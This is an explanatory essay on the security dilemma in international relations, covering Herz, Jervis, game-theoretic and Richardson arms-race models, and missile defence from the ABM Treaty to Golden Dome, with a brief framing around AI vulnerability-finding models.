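# The security dilemma in AI: how defensive build-ups create new threats

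## What is a security dilemma, and how does it become a spiral?

A security dilemma arises when one actor's steps to protect itself make others less secure, whatever its intentions. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the aim was to secure critical software before anyone could turn such models against it. Two months later Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese firm 360 Security Technology, argued that China, which had no place in the programme, needed an equivalent model as a deterrent (Shen, *Mutually assured disruption?*, 2026).

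Scholars first developed the idea to explain states and armies. John Herz, a German-born political scientist in the United States, coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side in anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above them that could protect them, have reason to fear attack or domination. To escape the power of others, they gather power of their own. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". This can happen even if nobody wants conquest. Herz applied the idea to individuals and groups as well as states, and he saw the nuclear stand-off of his day as an extreme case of a problem that human societies had always faced.

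The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing long afterwards often find two parties, each half in the right, set at cross-purposes by a "terrible predicament". He held that ordinary greed and wilfulness could produce such a conflict without any special villain. According to the essay *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), he traced the trouble to a "Hobbesian" fear that hides each side's peaceful intentions from the other. *‘To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place’* (2008), a study of Herz, notes that in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations* Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion.

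In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked "Why are we not all dead?" and answered that the dilemma is severe in some conditions and weak or absent in others. If it were always severe, we would expect far more war than history records. Bars on a house's windows, for example, alarm only burglars. Britain was in a similar position after the Napoleonic Wars, because the sea protected it and it could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and its leaders claimed a right to interfere in neighbouring states' politics to keep Austria safe.

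### How the spiral turns

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 is one of Jervis's examples of this process. No court or police force had authority over the two countries, so each had to provide for its own safety. Neither could be certain what the other wanted. Even a correct guess might not have stayed correct, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a satisfied state may become dissatisfied.

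Britain depended on trade and kept a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes. But the same ships could raid a coast or cut off a colony, and Germans knew that Britain could threaten their overseas trade in any quarrel. Germany then built a powerful navy. The British took this as proof of the danger they had feared and objected that the new fleet could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that the two navies were different because a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

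Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain. But he also blames much of the enmity on poorly chosen German policy, so fear explains only part of this case.

Leaders see the rival's response as confirming their fears because they know that their own aims are peaceful and assume that the rival knows it too. They therefore underestimate how threatening they look, a point that Jervis had already made in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. If the rival objects or arms, they conclude that it must be planning aggression, since they believe it has nothing to fear from them.

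Jervis gives a clear example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally asked whether any nation not planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that none did, and that any nation claiming otherwise should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By this reasoning, a Soviet protest was itself evidence of guilt, and it is hard to see what an innocent but frightened Soviet government could have said. Jervis reports that by the mid-1970s, 36 per cent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were primarily defensive, whereas less than twenty years earlier officers had been arguing over whether the Soviet Union wanted to control the whole world or only to expand.

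The same blind spot removes a reason to limit military spending. A leader who sees no downside to new weapons except their price will buy more whenever in doubt, because extra arms look like the cautious choice.

Scholars differ over whether a spiral requires misperception. Stephen Van Evera, in course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, prefers to reserve the term "spiral model" for self-feeding conflicts fuelled by misperception, and to treat the tragic spirals of security competition separately. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), reads Jervis more broadly. On his reading, the security dilemma is the "rational foundation" of the spiral model, in which fearful actors answer each other's defensive steps until hostility or war results. Two governments could then reason correctly, want only safety and still become enemies. Game theory and arms-race equations formalise this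 case. Better understanding would end a spiral that came purely from error, but it would do much less for two clear-sighted governments that arm because neither can be sure of the other's future intentions. In that case, someone has to change the weapons or the means of inspection.

Some spirals lead only to hostility and expensive arsenals, but others end in war. A state that does not want its rival's territory may still start the war. It may attack preventively, to stop the rival from growing stronger later, or pre-emptively, because it believes the rival is about to strike. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example of pre-emption. Preventive war can appeal even to its critics. Jervis quotes the German chancellor Bismarck, who once called it "suicide from fear of death" but also said that no government that thought war inevitable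 would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment.

### When the rival is ambitious

So far the actors have mostly been status quo states, which want only to keep what they have. An expansionist state wants more. The deterrence model is the account in which conflict comes from such an ambitious actor, who meets too little resistance. (The name is a little misleading, since fearful states also practise deterrence in the ordinary sense of threatening to retaliate.)

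Course notes on American foreign policy from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the spiral model and the deterrence model have the same form. In both, a government adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the rival to comply. In a spiral, the government threatens and arms, and a frightened rival resists harder. In the deterrence model, it makes concessions, and an ambitious rival takes them for weakness and asks for more. A government should therefore reassure a fearful rival but stand firm against an ambitious one, and either policy does harm when used on the wrong rival.

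British leaders in the 1930s tried to avoid a spiral. Many in Britain believed that more skilful conciliation could have avoided the First World War, which disposed them to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thought their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but because Hitler's Germany did not accept it, the policy "helped destroy Europe".

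A rival's arms do not show which model applies. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could any longer attack Germany successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His suspicion was well founded, but Japan's spokesman at the London naval conference of 1930 had reasoned about the United States in the same way. The Americans insisted on holding Japan to 60 per cent of their own strength in heavy cruisers, and Japan wanted 70. The spokesman argued that the difference would make an American attack possible, and that the Japanese public would conclude that Washington wanted to keep that possibility open. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters, but the ratio did not show what Washington intended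 to do with its advantage.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that whether fearful states can arm without alarming each other depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given technology and geography. He measured it in two ways. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If less, each side can restore its safety with a smaller build-up than the one that alarmed it, so the responses shrink each round and the arms race dies out. The second is whether a state with given forces does better to strike first or to absorb its rival's first strike. If striking first is better, a state that fears being attacked has a reason to attack.

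The other variable is distinguishability, the degree to which others can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. A fortress is easy to classify because it cannot advance into anyone's territory, but most weapons are harder. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Even forts can help an aggressor. Hitler's foreign minister expected fortifications against France to change the calculations of every country in Central Europe. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis agreed with the British foreign secretary Sir John Simon that many cases are clear even though the line is blurred. Where the difference is visible, status quo states can recognise each other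 by what they buy, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to prepare an attack.

Crossing the two variables gives four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Status quo states arm and behave like aggressors. Arms races are likely, and crises tend to turn into wars. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. Status quo states can often all be safe at once if they react with restraint. |
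| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Status quo states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Status quo states have little reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the milder dilemma, in which defenders have the advantage but an army that guards a border can also attack across it. In that situation, rivals can learn more about a state's aims from how many weapons it buys than from what kind, though an insecure state may also buy too many.

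No case fits the doubly dangerous world completely, but Europe before 1914 came close. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded most leaders that the attacker would win the next war too, and this belief led each army to hurry to mobilise before the others once war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis says that Europe would have been doubly stable had its leaders understood the technology they already had. Ignorance can also reduce the danger. Jervis thinks the 1950s, when the nuclear powers relied on bombers and missiles that were easy to destroy on the ground, would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how exposed those forces were. He also admits that his theory cannot easily explain why the European powers got through several crises before 1914 without a war.

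Nuclear weapons are an odd case in this scheme because nobody can defend a city against them. But a state can have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. An attacker would then bring about its own destruction, which has much the same effect as giving the defence the advantage. Missile submarines were especially suitable for this in 1978 because they were hard to find and their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. Two superpowers that relied on them, and did not take limited nuclear war seriously, would live in the doubly stable world.

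Very effective methods of hunting submarines would move both superpowers into the world where offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart but the offence has the advantage. A status quo state could then show its good faith by not threatening the other side's submarines, but Jervis was not confident that it would. A government that knows it would never exploit such an advantage is likely to believe that its rival will not feel threatened when it seeks one.

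## When does arming for defence leave both sides less safe?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave and catch a rabbit alone, though it would make a poorer meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, so none gains by cheating the others, but the hunt fails if each suspects that someone else will leave. Jervis used this story, which game theorists call the stag hunt, to describe states that would all be content with few weapons.

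Such a state ranks mutual restraint first, then being armed while its rival is not, then mutual arming, and last being unarmed while its rival is armed. In the prisoner's dilemma the first two outcomes are swapped, because each government would most like to be the only one with weapons. The numbers below are invented, but they are consistent with both rankings.

| Outcome for a government | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
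|---|---|---|
| Both sides show restraint | 4 | 3 |
| It arms and the rival does not | 3 | 4 |
| Both sides arm | 2 | 2 |
| The rival arms and it does not | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by arming whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or arms (2 instead of 0). If the two governments play only once, both arm and get 2 instead of the 3 they could have had. Reassurance doesn't help, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would arm to exploit it. In the stag hunt, a government with the same certainty would hold back too. It would arm only if it feared that its rival might, which is why the stag hunt suits status quo states. Jervis adds that players who expect to repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely also have reason to give up arming as long as the others do.

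Officials have sometimes drawn up such rankings themselves. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson wrote that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a railway, while Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson favoured building. He never considered the fourth outcome, in which neither country built, although it was the only one that might have made restraint attractive. He also assumed that a railway would be defensive in British hands and offensive in Russian ones.

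Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. He wanted scholars to study how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. His objection is fair, since the games have only two moves and no bargaining, but they are still useful for the narrower purpose of working out how much trust a peaceful government needs before it can safely hold back.

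### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability, in a government's own estimate, that its rival will show restraint. With the stag hunt payoffs, the government can expect:

- from restraint, 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from arming, 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is at least as good as arming when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A government that prefers mutual restraint and thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should therefore still arm.

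Now suppose that mountains, fortifications or sheer size make it less disastrous not to arm when a rival does, so that this outcome is worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and the threshold falls to one half. The same government can now hold back, even though its estimate is still 60 per cent.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. In a stag hunt, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today may leave to chase a rabbit even if he trusts his companions. American officials disagreed over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. The two camps could have reached opposite conclusions even if they had agreed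 about Soviet intentions.

The calculation applies to the rival too, so a state may benefit from making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American defence analysts argued that both superpowers would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened sites. But a well-protected rival is harder to coerce and may use its protection as cover for aggression. Jervis's ideal is a situation where a state loses little if the other side cheats but a great deal if cooperation collapses. In the example, cutting the payoff for mutual arming from 2 to 1 (with the worst outcome back at 0) also lowers the threshold to one half.

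This remedy can fail between governments that want to exploit each other. If mutual arming becomes the worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm and the other must back down. The benefit of strong defences also depends on the model. In the formal model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

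So far we have taken a government's estimate p as given, but the rival's choice also depends on what the rival expects. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, address this by assuming two types of player. Normal players have stag hunt preferences, and bad players always arm. With the original payoffs, peace is possible only if each side thinks the other is at most one-third likely to be bad.

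Two countries may both arm even if only one of them is distrusted. Suppose everyone knows that country A is normal, but A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that country B is bad. A will arm. Even if B is normal, it will foresee this and arm too, because its poor reputation has turned a harmless neighbour into a threat. Even complete mutual trust does not guarantee peace, because two normal countries will both arm if each expects the other to, and neither will regret its choice.

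Taking turns can help. If B sees A's move and answers in kind, A can no longer get the payoff of 3 from arming alone. Arming then brings A a certain payoff of 2, while restraint brings 4 if B is normal and 0 if B is bad. To choose restraint, A needs to think B is only one-half likely to be normal, instead of two-thirds. But if a normal B mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one a quarter of the time, and arms whenever it does, A's threshold returns to two-thirds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that moving in sequence undermines peace only when the fear of such mistakes is large enough.

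Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a much more pessimistic result by changing what the countries are unsure about. In their model, each country knows its rival's character but is unsure of the offence-defence balance. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if offence has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence has it. Each country gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the balance.

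A country whose reading clearly favours the offence will arm. A country whose reading is slightly better for the defence will arm too. It knows that its rival's reading is about as likely to be lower than its own as higher, and it expects a rival with a lower reading to arm. The chance that the rival shows restraint is therefore at most about one half, less than the two-thirds the country needs to hold back. The same reasoning then applies to a country with a slightly better reading still, and so on up to readings that leave no doubt that the defence is ahead. Both countries end up arming even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain too.

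No cabinet reasons through dozens of such steps, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others see them. They also find that cooperation still fails when one country can send messages beforehand, although talk mattered more in earlier models with other kinds of uncertainty. In this version, the chain breaks if the required trust falls to one half, so the safer payoffs in the earlier example would stop it.

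### What a rival learns from a build-up

These games treat trust as fixed before anybody acts, but governments in a spiral become more suspicious as they watch each other arm. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that this suspicion can grow without psychological bias.

Each state in his model is either a security seeker or greedy. Each gathers private intelligence about the other, which is right more often than wrong and leaves it either trusting or fearful. A state therefore does not know what its rival wants or how dangerous its rival believes it to be. In the first round the states decide whether to build weapons and whether to attack, and in the second they decide only whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

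In the equilibrium that produces an upward spiral, greedy states and fearful security seekers build up their arms, but trusting security seekers do not. A state that sees its rival arming can therefore rule out the most harmless of these types, and has good reason to be more afraid.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Let m be the observer's estimate, before any build-up, that the rival is greedy, and let q be the chance that a security seeker would arm. If greedy states always arm, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives the new estimate:

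m / (m + (1 − m)q)

If m = 1/4 and q = 1/2, the observer's estimate rises from 25 to 40 per cent, past the one-third limit in the stag hunt above. The observer is then no longer willing to hold back. It has made no mistake, yet the rival may have been a frightened security seeker all along.

How much a build-up reveals about a state's motives depends on q, the observer's estimate of the probability that a security seeker would arm in the same position. If every security seeker would arm, q = 1 and the build-up reveals nothing. An observer who believes that no innocent state would arm sets q = 0 and takes the build-up as proof of greed. Acheson and Connally reasoned in much this way about NATO. A leader who understands that his own weapons frighten others will choose a higher q and treat the rival's weapons as weaker evidence of greed.

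Restraint is informative for the same reason. Kydd found that weak states, and states that arms races and war would hurt most, are the most likely to refrain from building up arms to show benign intentions. His theory of costly signals began with this finding.

Kydd's model supports Glaser's broad reading of the spiral, which doesn't require misperception. But in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argued that spirals between two security seekers probably make up a small share of real conflicts, especially as information improves. He reasoned that if intelligence is usually right, a state that has come to look greedy usually is greedy. He applied this to the Cold War and largely sided with the traditional view that an initially trusting United States had faced an expansionist Soviet Union.

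Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute the general conclusion. In their model, two sides meet repeatedly, with a small chance each time that one mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. If both sides know when a mistake has occurred, two normal players eventually recognise each other and settle into peace. If they do not know, a country that has behaved peacefully and then sees its rival arm cannot tell whether the rival is bad or is responding to a hostile act it wrongly believes it saw. After a single error, both may stop learning about each other and remain in conflict permanently. This can happen with substantial probability even when mistakes are extremely rare.

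Part of the reason is that better intelligence makes false alarms rarer and therefore more convincing, so each one does more harm. The same formula applies if q is the chance of misreading a peaceful act. An observer who starts with a 10 per cent suspicion, and whose sources raise a false alarm only one time in twenty, will think the rival 69 per cent likely to be bad after one alarm.

Kydd's result holds within a very simple model. Each state chooses only once whether to build arms, so the model cannot trace a race that lasts for decades. It also takes greed as given, without explaining why a state becomes or stops being greedy.

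### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, took up the long race directly. He served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of two countries, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out, is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms and t is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which the arsenals grow or shrink. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure "fatigue", or how much a country's own arsenal slows its further growth. The constants g and h are "grievances", which push a country to arm no matter how few arms the other has.

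The arsenals stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. If the fatigue coefficients are positive and ab > kl, the arsenals return to that point after a disturbance. To see why, suppose the first country permanently adds one unit of arms. The second adds l/b units before its fatigue balances its alarm. The first reacts to each of those with k/a units, so its original unit leads it to add another kl/(ab). If that number is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race dies down, while above 1 the rounds keep growing. Jervis's question about how many dollars of defence offset a dollar of attacking forces rests on the same idea.

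Let a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1. Then ab = 1 exceeds kl = 0.25, so the race settles at x = y = 2, where 0.5 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. If the two countries ignored each other (k = l = 0), each would stop at 1. Reacting to each other doubles both arsenals without putting either country ahead.

If k and l rise to 1.2 and everything else stays the same, kl is 1.44, so both countries' arms levels grow without limit. The equations still have a mathematical balance point, at −5 for each country, but two countries that start without weapons move steadily away from it. The table shows each country's level of arms if both start from zero.

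| Time | Reactions of 0.5 | Reactions of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

Without grievances (g = h = 0), both arsenals in a stable race shrink to nothing, because fear alone cannot keep them up. In an unstable race fear is enough, and any arms at all set off endless growth. Strong reactions can also lead to disarmament. If the second pair of countries has some goodwill instead of a grievance, with g = h = −1, the balance moves to 5 each. The two countries race upwards if both start above that level, but if both start below it, each one's cuts encourage the other's and they disarm.

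A third country can destabilise a stable pair. Suppose that each of three countries has a fatigue coefficient of 1 and reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone would reach stable levels of arms, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 1. With all three, each country reacts to two arsenals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue coefficient, so the arsenals keep growing.

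Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His countries have no aims and, unlike Kydd's states, do not try to guess what the other will do next. Their only budget constraint is fatigue. The model does not include a decision to go to war, so an unstable race could equally end in bankruptcy. "Stable" refers only to the size of the arsenals. Two countries might hold constant numbers of weapons and still each be tempted to strike first because those weapons are so exposed to surprise attack.

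The equations also fit some technologies better than others. According to Smith, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that Richardson's assumptions break down for new military technologies with increasing returns, where each further investment yields more than the last. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) points out that races to invent something new, such as advanced AI, also carry different risks from competitions to stockpile existing arms.

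### How well the equations fit real arms races

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race, and he took this as support. The support is weak, because a politically influential arms industry could produce the same curve in each country without any reaction to the other side. Both sides might also have been responding to a third power. Paul Diehl also objects, in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War* (2020), that Richardson added up the spending of all the allies on each side, which hides the decisions of individual states and assumes that allies behave as one.

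Later researchers estimated the equations country by country, but Smith concludes that there is only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type relationships between countries' military spending or capabilities. Spending by India and Pakistan did fit an action-reaction pattern fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

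Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some long-run connection between the two countries' military spending. It was not the kind that Richardson's equations imply, even though Greece and Turkey look like an obvious case of an arms race, as hostile neighbours who watch each other closely. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, modelled the rivalry as a repeated game instead of using these equations. They assumed that each country chose a high or a low share of military spending in each period, and estimated how likely the pair was to move from one combination of choices to another.

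These failures do not conclusively refute Richardson's equations, because he never specified whether x should be money, warheads or ships, or how quickly a country should respond. A poor fit may come from the researcher's choice of measure. The same looseness makes the successes less impressive, because a researcher can keep changing the measure until the equations fit. The equations are safer to use for thinking about when countries' reactions to each other escalate than for forecasting defence budgets.

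Whether arms races lead to war is a separate dispute. Michael Wallace argued in 1979 that they were very likely to, and his article attracted wide attention during the campaign for nuclear disarmament. According to Diehl, the study was badly flawed and nobody could replicate it. Scholars now agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but still disagree over whether the weapons help to cause wars or are only a symptom of rivalries already heading towards war.

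## How can a shield against nuclear missiles threaten the other side?

Missile defence is the clearest case of a defensive weapon that makes a rival less safe. Nuclear powers depend for their safety on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Interceptors cannot destroy a city or occupy territory, but they can stop a retaliating missile as easily as an attacking one.

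### The arithmetic of a partial shield

Suppose country A has a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles, and its rival B has 100 missiles. If B strikes first with all of them, 10 get through. That would be a catastrophe, so A cannot feel safe behind its shield. Now suppose A strikes first and destroys 90 of B's missiles on the ground. B retaliates with the remaining 10, and only one gets through, a loss that a reckless leader might accept.

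The shield stops 90 of 100 missiles when B attacks first and 9 of 10 when B retaliates, so ten get through in the first case and only one in the second. The prospect of ten nuclear explosions will deter almost any government, but some might risk one.

Real shields favour the attacker even more, because they run out of interceptors. Suppose A has 60 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the missile it meets. Against 100 missiles, A can engage only 60 and destroys 54 on average, so 46 arrive. If A strikes first and only 10 missiles survive to be fired back, it can fire six interceptors at each. The chance of a missile getting past all six is one in a million if the failures are independent. (They may not be, since a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other five.) A shield that is nearly useless against a full attack can therefore look adequate against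 a weak retaliation.

B can feel threatened even if it doesn't believe A is planning a war, because A's future leaders might be tempted to start one. B has several ways to make sure it can again land ten hits in retaliation, and the table shows how each would affect A.

| What B does | Missiles B fires in retaliation | Hits on A in retaliation | Hits on A if B strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 10 |
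| Builds 900 more missiles | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Fires on warning, before A's missiles land | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Switches to weapons that evade the shield | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The figure of 900 assumes that A could still destroy nine in ten of a much larger force. If A could destroy only 90 missiles no matter how many B had, 90 more would be enough. A cautious planner in B will tend to choose the higher number.

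With 900 more missiles, or with weapons that evade the shield, B could land 100 hits in an all-out attack, as many as before A built anything. If A has overrated its shield and it stops only half of the incoming missiles, 500 of B's 1,000 missiles would hit. B could also fire on warning, which requires no new missiles and costs very little, but it might then start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

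### From the Moscow system to the ABM Treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences around Moscow. The main American reply was MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. An extra warhead cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop it, so the defender was at a large disadvantage by Jervis's test of how many dollars of defence offset a dollar of attacking forces.

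Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, tried to talk the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin out of missile defence at a summit in June 1967. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence was not. Three months later McNamara argued in public that each side would answer the other's shield with more offensive weapons and that neither would be safer. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a light shield anyway, against China. President Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the military chiefs to build a shield, and an election was a year away.

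McNamara also warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear technology, meaning that once a weapon works, there is pressure to deploy far more of it than anyone needs. The history of MIRV supports his warning. Military planners liked MIRV because it let them cover more Soviet targets, whether or not Moscow built defences. The United States began deploying it in 1970 and continued after agreeing with the Soviet Union in 1972 to limit the missile defences that were its main justification.

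MIRV also made a first strike more attractive. If each side has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can send 150 warheads against the other side's 100 silos with only 50 missiles and keep the other 50 in reserve. The United States had developed MIRV in response to a Soviet shield around one city, but the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared that these missiles could destroy American silos and so weaken the American deterrent.

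The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which a later protocol reduced to one site. Both governments thus agreed to leave most of their people exposed. The American think tank NIPP (2025) describes the reasoning that a protected United States might feel confident enough to start a nuclear war, and that a rival who feared this might build more weapons or strike first in a crisis. By this reasoning, American vulnerability reassures the rival.

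The treaty allowed a less threatening kind of shield, one that guards missile silos. Such a shield helps a country retaliate but does little to protect it from retaliation if it attacks first. The United States built one in North Dakota. It opened in 1975 and closed within months because it was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack.

### Reagan's shield and the end of the treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that aimed to make nuclear missiles useless. He conceded in his speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like "fostering an aggressive policy". Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reports that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union" and argued that nobody can separate offensive from defensive weapons. The two governments had held the opposite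 positions in 1967, when the Soviet premier supported missile shields and the American defence secretary argued against them.

Reagan himself thought a shield could be dangerous in other hands. In a 1987 statement, he praised members of Congress for understanding how dangerous it would be if the Soviet Union had a defence "and we did not" (Reagan Library, 1987). He had offered to share the technology, but at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

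Reagan may well have been sincere, but he had a reason to give the speech besides the Soviet threat. It was one of a series meant to rally support for his Pentagon budget. Time noted that he gave it 33 minutes after the House of Representatives had voted to cut his proposed 10 per cent increase in that budget by more than half.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left the following June. His administration wanted to stop a handful of missiles from a state such as North Korea. NIPP observes that the resulting system is meant only for limited attacks. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors, while Russia had well over a thousand warheads on its deployed missiles and bombers, so the system posed little danger to Russia's ability to retaliate.

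The same shield was a more serious threat to China. In the early 2000s, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, and an American first strike might have left very few. Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States should try to keep a "damage-limitation capability" against China, meaning the ability to substantially reduce the harm from an all-out Chinese retaliation. Any success at this weakens China's deterrent, even if the United States only wants to save American lives.

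In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled several new Russian weapons, including a hypersonic glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean without meeting a missile shield. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026), the physicists Lamb and Grego treat the announcement as a direct response to the American withdrawal. The political scientist James Fearon is more cautious. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he writes that Russian worries about missile defence "appear to have contributed". His caution seems right, because Putin spoke less than three weeks before a presidential election and the glider grew out of Soviet research from the 1980s.

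### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a programme, now called Golden Dome, to defend the United States against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, gave the first public details of the plan in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to combine existing systems by 2028 to defend against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders, and to add newer technology by 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein expects his programme to cost $185 billion over ten.

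The 2028 stage should worry Russia less than the full plan, because protecting the people who would order retaliation strengthens the American second strike without doing much to weaken Russia's. But the order also calls for ways of destroying an enemy's missiles before launch. The United States could then destroy some of a rival's missiles first and use the shield against the rest, as in the arithmetic above.

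Xi Jinping and Putin drew this conclusion in May 2025, when their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". They also accused unnamed nuclear powers of preparing for a first strike, expecting defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Their earlier joint statements had dealt with American missile defence only briefly, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reports that they repeated the charge in May 2026 and called Washington irresponsible for not working on a successor to the New START treaty. New START had limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until February 2026.

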